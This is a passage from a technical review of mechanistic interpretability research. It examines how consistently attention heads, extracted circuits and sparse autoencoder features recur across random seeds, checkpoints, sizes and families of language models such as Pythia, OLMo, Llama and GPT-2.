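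Layer position was less consistent. In Pythia-14M, which has six layers, the strongest previous-token heads appeared in layer 3 in some seeds and layer 4 in others. Across sizes, scores showed some sign of peaking in the middle layers and were lower on average in later layers. The results on layer position, unlike those on timing, also changed when Trott divided attention to the previous token by each token's attention to itself.

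As models got larger, their previous-token heads began to form slightly earlier, strengthened faster and reached a higher peak score. The peak rose by about 0.07 for every tenfold increase in parameters (assuming base-10 logarithms, which Trott uses elsewhere in the paper), or roughly 0.1 between the smallest and largest models. Part of this rise may occur because larger models have more heads, since the best of 410M's 384 heads will tend to score higher than the best of 14M's 24 even if the heads are no better on average. The difference in onset is measured only coarsely, because just four of the 16 checkpoints come after the first 1,000 steps and few fall in the period when the scores rise most.

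Trott also compared models of different sizes and found that pairs of larger models had more similar trajectories than pairs of smaller ones. He relates this to the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, the proposal that bigger models trained on more data come to represent the world in the same way. The pattern wasn't entirely consistent, since by one measure the 410M seeds differed more from the other sizes than the 70M and 160M seeds did.

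Trott anticipates the objection that these heads are too simple and the models too closely related. He answers that if generalisation were impossible even here, there would be little point in looking for it elsewhere. The study therefore supports a claim such as "by a few thousand steps, some head in every Pythia model attends mostly to the previous token", but it gives no reason to expect the same regularity from a 26-head circuit.

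### An attention pattern is not a causal role

Trott measured only where heads attend, and he acknowledges that this cannot establish what they contribute to the model's predictions. The study therefore tests claims about when heads develop and where they are in the model, for heads matched only by their attention patterns.

Attention heads in two sizes of Pythia can behave alike on one phrase but differently when the phrase is reworded. Rivière and Trott (2025), in *Start Making Sense(s)*, studied how models settle the meaning of an ambiguous word, such as "lamb" in "marinated lamb" and "friendly lamb". In both Pythia-14M and Pythia-410M, they found heads that attended strongly from "lamb" to the word before it, and whose attention grew as the model got better at separating the meanings. They then changed the phrase to "friendly sort of lamb". The strongest head in the 14M model now attended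 mainly to "of", because it had mostly been attending to the previous token, which happened to be the informative one in the original phrase. Several heads in the 410M model still attended to "friendly".

When Rivière and Trott disabled the queries and keys of the disambiguation heads, performance fell about 30 times more in the 14M model than in the 410M model, even though the 410M model's heads look better when judged by attention. In the 410M layer that best separated the meanings, disabling the chosen heads did no more harm than disabling ordinary heads from the same layers. The larger model has 16 times as many heads, so others may perform the same function. Rivière and Trott also chose the 410M heads because their attention was consistent across different phrasings, and other heads may matter more for the original sentences.

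*Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure* (Xu, 2026) provides the most direct evidence. It compares three models with about a billion active parameters: Pythia 1B, OLMo 1B and OLMoE 1B-7B. The last two are open models from the Allen Institute for AI, and OLMoE is a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only a few of its many MLP blocks. On the Mary and John sentences, all three prefer the right name, "Mary", to "John" nearly every time. Xu selected heads in each model by their attention patterns, including the name mover and S-inhibition patterns known from GPT-2 small, then ablated one group at a time by replacing each head's output with its average. The table gives the percentage-point change in how often the right name was the model's top prediction.

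| Heads ablated | Pythia 1B | OLMo 1B | OLMoE 1B-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous-token | −82 | +6 | +26 |
| Induction | −1 | −3 | −1 |
| Name mover | +7 | −17 | −18 |
| S-inhibition | −33 | −32 | +1 |

All three models have heads with each of these patterns, but the group that matters most is previous-token heads in Pythia, S-inhibition heads in OLMo and name movers in OLMoE. Position doesn't predict which group matters most either. The top five S-inhibition candidates are within layers 8 to 13 in every model (only layer 12, head 1 appears in two models' top five), but ablating them reduces OLMo's correct answers by a third and doesn't reduce OLMoE's.

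Ablating Pythia's previous-token heads probably didn't just break the model, because ablating the same heads had no effect on another task, completing "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" with a later year. As a control for the name mover and S-inhibition groups, Xu ablated ten random sets of heads from the same layers. In OLMoE, the random sets lowered performance by 0.5 points on average, compared with 18 for the name movers. In OLMo, the random sets lowered it by 9.6 points on average, with a spread of almost 9, compared with 17 for the name movers, so OLMo's name movers may be no more important than other heads in those layers.

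A group of heads can contribute even where the table shows a zero. Ablating OLMoE's S-inhibition heads cut the average logit difference from 3.95 to 0.95, so the model still predicted "Mary", but by a much smaller margin. In Pythia, ablating the name movers alone slightly improved performance. When Xu ablated them together with the S-inhibition heads, accuracy fell to 37.6%, lower than with only the S-inhibition heads ablated, and the model favoured "John". Pythia's name movers apparently do contribute when the S-inhibition heads are missing.

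A head can have the expected attention pattern and still work against the task. On prompts that state where two people live and then ask about one of them, Xu selected the five Pythia heads that attended most to the relevant city. Ablating them raised accuracy from 49.0% to 86.4%. Four of the five turned out to be attention sinks, heads that put most of their attention on the first token regardless of the text. After Xu excluded heads of that type, the next five supported the task. The same exclusion failed in OLMo, where some of the attention sinks supported the task. *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (2025) reports a similar split in 180 small transformers, some of which had learned to treat their input as nested. Ablating one kind of head with a hierarchical attention pattern made the models' behaviour less nested, and ablating another kind made it more nested.

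Xu compares models from different families, with different training data and one training run per model, so the results don't show that two sizes of Pythia would differ as much. Training Pythia 1B with another seed might also have given different numbers. The groups contain different numbers of heads, so ranking them by effect size is risky. Xu also reports that GPT-2 small prefers the right name in only 57% of cases, where Wang and colleagues measured 99.3% on similar sentences, and doesn't explain the discrepancy. The central point still holds, because it requires only a few clear cases in which heads with the same attention pattern matter in one model and not in another. A claim about what a component does in a target model therefore has to be based on an intervention in that model.

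The intervention must also affect only the head being tested. A convenient way to try to switch off a head in code is to set part of the attention layer's output to zero, but the layer has already mixed its heads together by then, so this removes a bit of every head. *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (2026) compares this shortcut with zeroing the head before the mixing, across the 144 heads of one model. The two sets of effects were almost uncorrelated (0.057), and their lists of the five most important heads did not overlap.

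## Measure how much the explanation varies within one model

A researcher comparing explanations from two models needs to know the repeat agreement, which is how far two explanations of the same behaviour agree when both come from the same model. A difference between models means little unless it is larger than the difference between repeats. For example, suppose the circuits for a task in a base model and its chat version share half their heads. Fine-tuning may have changed how the model does the task, but if two circuits extracted from the base model alone would also share only half their heads, the comparison is no evidence of a change.

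### Extracting a circuit

Wang and colleagues traced the circuit for the Mary and John sentences largely by hand. Researchers have since automated most of the work, and the programs go through roughly the same steps:

1. Collect prompts for the task, pair each clean prompt with a corrupt one, and choose a measure of performance such as the logit difference.
2. Treat the model as a graph. The nodes are attention heads and MLP blocks, and an edge runs from each node to every later node that can read its output from the residual stream.
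3. Score each edge by how much the output changes when the edge carries its value from the corrupt run.
4. Prune the edges that matter least.
5. Run what is left on its own, with corrupt values on all the other edges, and measure its faithfulness.

*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) counts 80,581 edges in Pythia-410M, so testing each one on many prompts is slow. The paper uses ACDC, an algorithm that combines scoring and pruning. ACDC tests the edges one at a time and permanently removes an edge if corrupting it changes the output by less than a threshold. Each removal changes the network used for the next test, so a small difference early on can decide which of two equally good routes survives.

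Edge attribution patching (EAP) is faster because it estimates all the scores at once. If an edge carries $a_{\text{clean}}$ in the clean run and $a_{\text{corrupt}}$ in the corrupt run, and $L$ is the measure of performance, then

$$\text{score} \approx (a_{\text{corrupt}} - a_{\text{clean}})\cdot\frac{\partial L}{\partial a}$$

The derivative describes how $L$ responds to a tiny change, so the estimate is wrong wherever the effect of a large change isn't proportional to its size. A variant called EAP-IG reduces this error by averaging the derivative over several points between the corrupt and clean inputs.

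### Jaccard overlap

The usual measure of agreement between two circuits $A$ and $B$ is the Jaccard index, the number of parts they share divided by the number of different parts they contain between them:

$$J(A,B)=\frac{|A\cap B|}{|A\cup B|}$$

If two circuits each have 20 of GPT-2 small's 144 heads and share 14 of them, they contain 26 different heads between them, and the index is 14/26 = 0.54. Two random sets of 20 heads would share about 20 × 20/144 = 2.8 heads and score about 0.075. An overlap of 0.54 is far above chance, and each circuit contains 70% of the other's heads. To score above 0.8, the circuits would have to share at least 18 heads.

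The index is hard to interpret when circuits differ in size. A 20-head circuit that lies entirely inside a 40-head circuit scores only 0.5. Chance overlap also grows with circuit size, so two independently chosen random sets, each containing half of GPT-2 small's heads, would score about 0.33. The index counts every part equally, however much the circuit depends on it.

### Settings and samples

The person extracting a circuit chooses the prompts, the corruption method, the type of ablation, the performance metric, the rule for combining scores across prompts, and the threshold. Any of these can change the result. Makou and colleagues found that changing ACDC's threshold by a factor of 2.5 changed circuit size by a factor of two to three. When they used ACDC and EAP-IG to extract circuits of the same size from the same data, the overlap between the two methods' circuits ranged from 0.28 to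 0.60, depending on the model.

Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (*Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, 2026) varied the settings of EAP and its variants on Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct. On the task of completing a range of years, two combinations of settings gave circuits of 28 and 10 edges with an overlap of 0.086, though they disagreed with the model about equally often, on 19% and 20% of prompts. The difference in size explains part of the low overlap, but the overlap would have been 0.36 if the larger circuit had contained the smaller one.

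They also asked how much the result depends on the sample of prompts. In GPT-2 small, they calculated exact scores for every edge on individual prompts and found that the standard deviation of an edge's score was often about half its mean. With EAP's estimates, it was often larger than the mean. Some of this variation is real, since an edge may matter more for some sentences than for others, and averaging removes much of the rest. Even if the standard deviation equals the mean, an average over 100 prompts has a standard error of only 10% of the mean. The circuit becomes unstable at the pruning step, where an edge with a score close to the threshold can be kept for one sample of prompts and removed for the next.

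Méloux and colleagues created 100 new datasets for each task by drawing prompts from the original dataset with replacement (bootstrapping), and extracted a circuit from each. Across three tasks and three models (GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama-3.2-1B), the average overlap between these circuits was 0.561. Surprisingly, the overlap was higher with entirely new prompts from the same generator (0.790) and with paraphrased prompts (0.799, from only two of the tasks). One possible reason is that drawing with replacement leaves out more than a third of the prompts and repeats others, which has much the same effect as using a smaller dataset.

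Circuits from the Llama models were less stable than circuits from GPT-2 small, and instruction tuning made little difference. The paper concludes that reliable circuits are harder to find in more capable models. This may be true, but the models come from different families, and many of the Llama circuits reproduced the model's behaviour poorly. On the Mary and John task, the circuits from Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct had between 3 and 12 edges, and their predictions differed from the model's on at least 69% of prompts. Instability in such inaccurate circuits is weak evidence that accurate ones would also be unstable.

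### More than one valid circuit

A larger sample reduces the noise in the scores but doesn't help if several circuits explain the behaviour equally well. An explanation is identifiable if it is the only one that meets researchers' standards. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) checked whether explanations are identifiable in networks small enough for them to try every possible circuit.

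One of these networks had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1. They found 85 circuits that gave the right answer every time when run alone. Each circuit could be read as a combination of logic gates in 536 different ways on average. They then worked in the opposite direction, starting from two different algorithms for XOR and looking for groups of neurons that behaved like the algorithms' intermediate steps. They tested each match causally, by checking that changing the neurons changed the output exactly as expected from the algorithm. Both algorithms passed, and between them they could be matched to groups of neurons in 159 different ways.

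The number of circuits overstates how much they vary, because two circuits that differ by a single connection count as two. The two algorithms are harder to dismiss, because both passed a strict causal test in the same network. Preferring the simplest explanation didn't single one out either.

Larger networks had more valid explanations. When the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000. Networks that had to compute several logic gates at once had fewer, although the decline levelled off after four gates. Language models are vastly larger than these networks but also perform many more tasks, so we can't predict from these experiments how many valid explanations a language model would have.

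Someone who only wants to predict what an intervention will do may be content with any explanation that predicts it correctly. Having more than one explanation for the same model, as with the group-multiplication networks that two teams explained differently, is more of a problem when comparing two models.

The 2026 paper by Méloux and colleagues distinguishes non-identifiability from instability. If an explanation isn't identifiable, even unlimited data would leave several candidates. Instability can have that cause, but it can also come from small samples or crude estimates, which researchers could improve. Researchers can't tell which of these is responsible just from seeing circuits change between extractions.

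### Different circuits for one mechanism

Makou and colleagues looked for the same problem in language models, using five sizes of Pythia from 70M to 1.4B. Each prompt has five random words, a target word, ten more random words, and then the first five again. The model should then predict the target, which is the kind of copying that induction heads perform. In four of the conditions, all the words in a prompt come from a single band, defined by how often words occur in Pythia's training data. The fifth condition samples words from all four bands in proportion to their frequency. Since the rule for copying is the same in every condition, a difference between circuits has to come from word frequency or from the extraction. They ran ACDC on three separately drawn datasets for each condition and model, which gave 75 circuits.

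| Model | Overlap, same band | Overlap, different bands | Accuracy on own condition | Accuracy on other conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 0.795 | 0.763 | 42% | 39% |
| Pythia-160M | 0.589 | 0.557 | 92% | 90% |
| Pythia-410M | 0.446 | 0.430 | 96% | 95% |
| Pythia-1B | 0.478 | 0.465 | 93% | 90% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.385 | 0.366 | 88% | 86% |

In Pythia-1.4B, two circuits extracted for the same word-frequency band overlap by only 0.385, and a circuit for rare words overlaps with one for common words by about 0.37. This difference is statistically reliable in every model, but it is small. Two circuits from the same band share between 8 and 55 more edges than two from different bands, and each circuit has between 400 and 3,600 edges. Someone who extracted only one circuit per band might well conclude from the low overlap that the model copies rare and common words in different ways,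 because they could not see that circuits for the same band differ almost as much.

The two accuracy columns come from a cross-condition transfer test, in which the researchers ran each circuit extracted from one condition on prompts from the other conditions. If the model had a separate mechanism for rare words, a circuit for common words should fail on them. On average, the circuits lost only one to three percentage points of accuracy.

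One exception to the averages is Pythia-1.4B, where circuits from the two lower-frequency bands got 92.1% of the higher-frequency prompts right, but circuits from the higher-frequency bands got only 71.7% of the lower-frequency prompts right. Makou and colleagues attribute this asymmetry to circuit size, because the circuits for rarer words keep slightly more edges and contain most of the other circuits' edges. They repeated the main comparisons on a grammar task, choosing "is" or "are" to agree with a subject. Transfer between bands was again high, but the asymmetry was reversed in four of the five models.

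The edges that appear in the circuits from all five conditions reproduce 71% of the full circuits' accuracy in Pythia-70M but only 14% in Pythia-1.4B. Edges that appear in at least three of the five recover at least 99% of circuit performance in every model above 70M. We would expect this if the model has several usable routes and ACDC keeps a different selection each time, leaving few edges common to every circuit. Previous-token and induction heads are concentrated in the shared part of the circuits.

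In another version of the transfer test, Makou and colleagues started from the edges common to all five conditions and added edges they describe as specific to one band. They then divided the average gain in accuracy on the other bands by the gain on that band. The ratio ranged from 81% in Pythia-70M to 97% in Pythia-1.4B. The added edges seem to include some that several bands share, because the gains match the entire gap between the common edges and the full circuit, and the paper reports elsewhere that edges found in only one band contribute almost nothing. Such sharing would make the high ratios less surprising.

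A test that doesn't use the circuits gives better evidence. Makou and colleagues took the residual stream at the last position of one prompt and patched it into a run on another. In models with at least 160M parameters, the output switched to the first prompt's target at least 94% of the time, and the rate was almost the same whether or not the two prompts came from the same band.

All five models showed a slight advantage, of 1.6 to 2.9 points, for a circuit's own band. The advantage was no longer significant when the researchers replaced corrupt values with zeros or averages, which they take as a sign that the corruption method produced it. But zeroing left the larger models close to chance on this task, where a real two-point advantage would be hard to see. ACDC also makes one decision per edge for all token positions, so the study could have missed bands that use the same edge at different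 positions.

### Counting edges that the circuit left out

Makou and colleagues show that the final check on a circuit can be far too lenient. Suppose a head sends its output to 50 later components and the extraction selects only two of those connections. An edge-level evaluation keeps only those two, but many studies use what Makou and colleagues call source-level evaluation, which keeps all 50 because the head belongs to the circuit.

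For the edges common to all five conditions, source-level evaluation raised measured accuracy by 22 points in Pythia-70M and by 85 points in Pythia-1.4B. In Pythia-1.4B, this made a set of edges that could hardly do the task look almost complete. Source-level evaluation is reasonable if the claim is only that certain heads are enough for the task. It doesn't test which connections the model uses for the task, and it can make two different sets of edges look equally good.

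### Could the test have found a real difference?

The bands would also have appeared interchangeable if the method never detected differences. To rule this out, Makou and colleagues trained ten small four-layer transformers on a task with two rules. A single token at the start of the prompt determines whether the model should copy a word from earlier in the prompt or ignore the prompt and answer from a memorised table. Seven of the models learned both rules. In six of these, ablating attention heads damaged only the copying and ablating MLP blocks damaged only the memorised answers, so the researchers knew in advance that the rules used different parts.

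In those six models, the same procedure found the difference. Circuits for the same rule had an average overlap of 0.789, compared with 0.211 for circuits for different rules, for which we would expect 0.141 from their sizes alone. Edges specific to one rule gave no benefit on the other. This is good evidence that the method can distinguish copying from memory, which are about as different as two mechanisms get. It is less clear that the method would distinguish two similar mechanisms in a pretrained model.

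### Similar circuits for unrelated tasks

The opposite mistake is to treat overlap as evidence of a shared mechanism. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) examined circuits for six tasks, including addition, the Mary and John task and school science questions. They used five models of 2 to 4 billion parameters from the Gemma 2, Llama 3.2 and Qwen3 families. For each of 1,000 examples of a task, they selected the top 10% of heads and MLP blocks. The task's circuit was the set of components selected in at least half of the examples.

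These circuits were consistent and would count as successful by the usual standards. With EAP-IG, the task circuit covered a median of 88.6% of the components selected for a single example. Ablating it usually did more damage than ablating a random set with the same numbers of heads and MLP blocks.

Li and Subramani then asked whether a circuit is specific to its task. If $\Delta_A^B$ is the drop in accuracy on task $A$ after ablating the circuit for task $B$, and there are $n$ tasks, the specificity gap for task $A$ is

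$$\Delta_A^A-\frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{B\neq A}\Delta_A^B$$

A gap of zero means ablating another task's circuit does as much harm as ablating the task's own circuit. The average gap was 0.7 percentage points with EAP-IG and 5.4 points with relevance patching, another fast scoring method.

Most of the overlap comes from MLP blocks. In Llama-3.2-3B, the six circuits shared 17 components, including 14 MLP blocks and one attention sink. An MLP block can do something different for each task, so its presence in two circuits does not mean the tasks share an algorithm. Even the components that belonged to only one of two circuits were rarely specific to that circuit's task. Addition was the exception, because ablating its exclusive components removed 95% of the accuracy on addition and 25% on the other tasks.

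Circuits made of individual MLP neurons had the reverse problem. Their specificity gaps were 27 to 29 points, but the task circuit covered only about 4% of the neurons selected for a single example. Preliminary results for sparse autoencoder features in Gemma-2-2B were similar. Researchers who switch to finer units to compare models more precisely may therefore find that the same units don't recur from one prompt to the next within one model.

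The choice of method also affected these circuits more than the choice of task did. The circuits that EAP-IG and relevance patching found for the same task had an average overlap of 0.23, while those that EAP-IG found for two different tasks had an average overlap of 0.56. If one team analyses the source model with EAP-IG and another analyses the target model with relevance patching, their circuits for the same task could differ more than EAP-IG's circuits for two different tasks.

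### Learned features depend on the seed

Sparse autoencoders have random starting points separate from the language model's. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained autoencoders on the same activations, in the same order, and changed only the seed. They paired the features of two autoencoders one to one to make the average cosine similarity as high as possible. Cosine similarity is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. For each feature, an autoencoder has one vector for detecting it and another for writing it back into the activation. They counted a feature as shared if both vectors gave it the same partner with a similarity of at least 0.7.

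In Pythia-160M, two autoencoders with about 33,000 features each shared 42% of their features. In Llama 3 8B, two autoencoders with 131,000 features each shared 30%. Even among nine autoencoders for Pythia-160M, about 35% of the features in any one appeared in none of the others. Some of the unshared features were easy to interpret. For example, one autoencoder had a feature for abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, while its counterpart in the other autoencoder responded to characters inside longer words.

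Agreement also depended on the autoencoder's settings. It was higher with smaller dictionaries and longer training. It was also higher for an older type of autoencoder, which penalises the total size of the feature activations, than for the newer TopK type, which keeps a fixed number of features active.

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) report a more reassuring result in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*. They trained 96 TopK autoencoders on one layer of GPT-2 and found that an average feature reappeared in about 75% of the other autoencoders. Most features reappeared either in nearly every autoencoder or in almost none. The 75% figure isn't directly comparable with Paulo and Belrose's figures, because the model, layer and dictionary size were different and a match required only similar writing vectors.

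The unstable features had little effect individually. Because they were active less often, Gerasimov and colleagues removed four of them for every stable feature, but this still harmed the reconstruction and the model's predictions much less than removing the stable features did. Many of the unstable features responded to word fragments or punctuation.

Unstable features also tended to lie in the same region of activation space from one seed to the next, even though their individual directions changed. If one autoencoder has three perpendicular directions and another has a direction midway between them, that direction's cosine similarity with each of the three is only 0.58. It therefore has no match, although it lies entirely within the space the three directions span. A researcher who finds a feature in the source model's dictionary but not in the target model's should therefore train a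 second dictionary on the target model, or fit a probe, before concluding that the target model doesn't represent the concept.

### Repeat, exchange and report

Researchers can measure this variation by extracting the circuit several times from each model, with a fresh draw of prompts each time. Makou and colleagues used three draws per condition and recommend at least five for models with a billion parameters or more. Each of their circuits took about ten GPU-hours. Méloux and colleagues recommend at least 100 bootstrap resamples, which is realistic only with a faster method such as EAP.

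Méloux and colleagues also tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if the average overlap between resamples is above 0.8. None of the five Pythia models reaches this level on the copying task, even for circuits from the same band. Yet a circuit from one draw works about as well on another draw's prompts as on its own. Low overlap is therefore a good reason not to rely on particular edges, but weak evidence that the mechanism itself varies.

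Keeping only the edges that appear in most extractions gives a more reliable circuit, and in the Pythia study it raised accuracy by about five points. A similar method works for features. Gerasimov and colleagues pooled the features from several autoencoders and built a new autoencoder from those that reappeared most often. It reconstructed activations about as well as the originals.

Before concluding from a low overlap that the mechanism has changed, a researcher should run each circuit on the other condition. This test also works between a base model and its chat version, or between two checkpoints, but not between models of different sizes, because a head in one has no fixed counterpart in the other. A high overlap also needs a control, and the best is the circuit for an unrelated task. If the source model's circuit for the Mary and John sentences resembles the target model's circuit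 for addition as closely as it resembles the target's circuit for the same sentences, the overlap probably reflects components used for many tasks.

Readers can't check any of this without knowing the settings, so a report should give the prompts, the type of corruption and ablation, the measure of performance, the threshold, and whether the evaluation kept whole nodes or only the selected edges. The threshold can differ between models. Makou and colleagues chose one for each size of Pythia by weighing the circuit's size against its faithfulness on the mixed condition. They then used the same threshold for every band, so that they could not tune it to produce a difference between bands.

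## Compare random seeds and training checkpoints

If an explanation holds in one training run but fails in another that differs only in its seed, it describes the first run and not the model family. An explanation that fails a few thousand steps later in the same run is even narrower. Seeds and checkpoints are the smallest changes a researcher can test, because the design, size and training data stay the same, so it makes sense to test them first. Most of the evidence comes from Pythia and models no larger than GPT-2 small.

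### Do the seeds behave alike?

Two runs can share an explanation of a behaviour only if both of them have the behaviour. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, measured how closely seeds agree in their predictions. They took five seeds of each of five Pythia sizes, from 14M to 410M, and compared next-token probabilities on a sample of 4,662 tokens that the models had not trained on. Their measure of disagreement is the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

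$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,p')=\sum_t p(t)\log\frac{p(t)}{p'(t)}$$

where $p(t)$ and $p'(t)$ are the probabilities that the two seeds give to token $t$. It is zero when the predictions are identical. If one seed gives two words 50% each and the other gives them 90% and 10%, it is about 0.51.

Agreement between seeds did not simply grow with training:

| Phase | Training steps | Agreement between seeds | State of the models |
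|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 0 to 16 | Hardly changes | All tokens get similar probabilities |
| Sharp convergence | 16 to 256 | Rises steeply | Predictions follow word frequency and ignore context |
| Sharp divergence | 256 to 2,000 | Falls steeply | Predictions begin to depend on context |
| Slow reconvergence | From 2,000 | Rises slowly, faster in larger models | Induction heads form |

The third phase is surprising because the models get better at predicting text throughout training, whatever their seed. At first, though, models with different seeds use context in different ways. In the last phase the larger models become more alike again, but the smallest hardly do, and they end up about as different from each other as they were before training.

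The similarity between models trained with different random seeds also depends on the word being predicted. By the end of training, their predictions are similar for frequent words and for function words such as "the" and "of". They are less similar for nouns, verbs and adjectives, and for rare tokens they differ more than they did at the start. An explanation of how a small model produces rare names may therefore fail for a model trained with another seed because that model produces different names.

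Fehlauer and colleagues found a similar pattern when the models had to tell grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones. They warn that the warm-up period, when the learning rate is still rising, coincides with the early phases and may have affected the results. As the toy networks showed, two models whose outputs agree may still work differently.

### How to match heads

Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*, examined whether training the same design twice on the same data produces the same attention heads. Because head order is arbitrary, head 5 in one model need not correspond to head 5 in the other, so they paired heads by what the heads do.

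They used attention matrices for this. The entry in row $i$ and column $j$ is the share of a head's attention at token $i$ that goes to token $j$. The rows and columns correspond to the tokens of the prompt, so an entry means the same thing in every run. The components of a head's output vector have no shared meaning across runs, because each run can arrange its residual stream differently.

The procedure has four steps:

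1. Pick a head in one run (the anchor) and a head in the same layer of another run. Give both models the same prompt, write each attention matrix out as one long list of numbers, and compute the cosine similarity of the two lists.
2. Repeat this for every prompt in a fixed set and average the results.
3. Do the same for every other head in that layer of the second run, and keep the highest average.
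4. Find the best match in each of the remaining runs as well, and average the best scores.

With $A_i^m(p)$ for the attention matrix of head $i$ in run $m$ on prompt $p$, a set $P$ of prompts, and $N$ runs, the stability of head $i$ is

$$S_i^{(m)}=\frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{n\neq m}\ \max_j\ \frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{p\in P}\cos\!\big(A_i^m(p),\,A_j^n(p)\big)$$

A score of 1 means that each of the other runs has a head with the same attention pattern. Scores between 0 and 1 are harder to interpret. A head scores 0.7 if its best match is 0.7 in every run, but also if its best match is perfect in half of the runs and 0.4 in the other half. The matching also isn't one-to-one, so several heads in the anchor can match the same head in another run.

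Even unrelated attention heads have a cosine similarity above zero, because the first token can attend only to itself, which gives every head's attention matrix the same first row. On a five-token prompt, a head that always attends to the previous token and a head that always attends to the current one share only that row, but their similarity is 0.2. On a 50-token prompt it is 0.02. When Bali and colleagues lengthened their prompts from 5 to 50 tokens, stability dropped sharply. They attribute this to the more varied interactions between tokens in longer texts, but part of the drop is probably because the shared first row counts for less in longer prompts.

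### Which heads recur

Bali and colleagues trained 1,210 models in 26 configurations, far more models than anyone could train at the size of a modern chat model. Twenty-four configurations covered every combination of layer count (2, 4 or 8), heads per layer (8 or 16), MLP blocks (with or without) and training algorithm (Adam or AdamW), with 50 runs each. The other two configurations used GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers, trained with either Adam or AdamW, with five runs each.

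Heads in the middle layers were the least stable. In one model with 8 layers and 8 heads per layer, average stability was 1.0 in layer 1 and about 0.70 in layer 5. The gap between the most and least stable layers was wider in deeper models. In the 8- and 12-layer models, the least stable layer was between 40% and 80% of the way through the network. The 12-layer models also trained on a different dataset, with 9 billion tokens instead of 2 billion, so they differed from the 8-layer models in more than depth.

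Part of the dip in the middle layers may come from how the score works, because a head is easier to match when many others resemble it. Within a single model, heads in the early and late layers resemble their neighbours, while heads in the middle layers have more distinctive patterns. A score of 1.0 in layer 1 could therefore arise because the heads in that layer are nearly identical and any of them would match. The low scores still show that a distinctive pattern in the middle layers of one run often has no close counterpart in the same layer of another.

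Bali and colleagues repeated the search for each head's counterpart across all layers and got slightly higher scores with the same overall shape. The best match for most heads was still at the same depth, though matches for middle-layer heads were more often in a neighbouring layer. Claims about a head's approximate depth are therefore more likely to hold in another seed than claims about its exact layer.

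The training algorithm had a large effect on stability. Layers with larger query weights tended to be less stable, which suggested that keeping the weights small might help. AdamW does this by applying weight decay separately from the rest of the update. It clearly improved stability in the 8- and 12-layer models and in all the models without MLP blocks, and made them almost no worse at predicting text. The evidence for the link with query weights is weaker than the evidence for AdamW's effect. Across layers, the correlation between query weight size and stability was −0.51 and −0.82 in the two GPT-2 small configurations but only −0.03 in one of the 8-layer ones. The perfect correlations listed for two-layer models are uninformative because a line always fits two points.

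Unstable heads are a bigger problem if they strongly affect the model's predictions. Bali and colleagues ablated each head of the anchor run by setting its output to zero, and measured how much worse the model became at predicting text. They conclude that unstable heads matter more in deeper layers. The evidence is thin, because they describe the correlations within layers as "small and somewhat noisy", and in many of the models each correlation comes from just eight heads.

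The residual stream looked more consistent between runs than the attention heads that write to it. Bali and colleagues compared it using centred kernel alignment (CKA), which measures how similar the activations for each pair of prompts are within each run, then compares these similarities between runs. CKA is on a different scale from the cosine similarity of attention matrices, so it is uncertain how much more consistent the residual stream is. CKA also ignores rotations, so two seeds can score highly because they organise prompts in the same way, even if a concept has a different direction in each. A high score is a reason to look for the concept in the second run, but the researcher still has to find its direction there.

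Deeper models had less stable heads, but Fehlauer and colleagues found that larger models agree more in their outputs. These results are compatible because many different sets of heads can add up to similar predictions, and the two studies used different models and data. We can't draw conclusions from either study about heads in models with billions of parameters. The earlier ablations in Pythia and OLMo also showed that a head's attention pattern isn't enough to determine what the head contributes.

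### Other comparisons between seeds

He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Same behavior, different mechanism*, used activation patching to compare models trained from different seeds. On the Mary and John task, they replaced the activations of a chosen set of heads with those from a donor sentence that has a different answer. If the output switches to the donor's answer, those heads carry the answer. They define the size of the circuit as the smallest number of heads for which the output switches more often than some threshold. They tried all 16,384 combinations of the 14 most influential heads in GPT-2 small and in five models with the same architecture that differ from one another only in seed.

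All six models solved the task at least 98.9% of the time. GPT-2 small needed three heads, while the other five models needed two each, and in each of those five exactly one pair was enough. GPT-2 small may differ because it had a different training recipe. But when He and colleagues raised the threshold to 95%, some of the five seeds needed two heads and others needed three.

A threshold may exaggerate this difference. If the best pair of heads succeeds 96% of the time in one seed and 94% in another, the first can count as needing two heads and the second three, although the models are nearly the same. The result supports a claim such as "two or three heads carry the answer in models of this design", which is much narrower than a claim about the full 26-head circuit.

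Earlier, *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* compared every pair of neurons across five GPT-2 models trained from different random seeds. Over 100 million tokens of text, only 1–5% of neurons consistently responded to the same inputs as a neuron in the other models. Most of these had a clear interpretation. Some also had recognisable effects, such as switching off an attention head or making the model's prediction more or less certain.

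*Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (2025), a follow-up that applies the approach to three checkpoints of five models, controls for chance matches. It counts a neuron as universal only if its correlation with its best match is more than 0.5 higher than its correlation with a randomly rotated copy of the other model's layer. A similar baseline would make scores for attention heads easier to interpret.

Models trained from different seeds can also look more alike when compared less closely. Wang, Baker and colleagues (2025), in *Embryology of a Language Model*, studied four seeds of a 3M-parameter model with 16 attention heads and no MLP blocks. For each head and each token in its context, they estimated how small changes to the head's weights affect the prediction of that token compared with predictions in general. They then turned the resulting 16 numbers per token into a two-dimensional map. In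 all four seeds, the same kinds of token, such as word endings, digits and repeated phrases, ended up in the same parts of the map, and the maps developed in similar ways during training.

The comparison of the maps is largely visual. In the most closely studied seed, one axis accounts for 95% of the variation at the end of training. That axis mostly reflects whether the heads as a group promote or suppress a token, so some of the resemblance between seeds could come from this one broad property. Still, the resemblance is evidence that different seeds can divide functions among their heads in similar ways, even when nobody can match the heads one by one.

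### Four tasks through training

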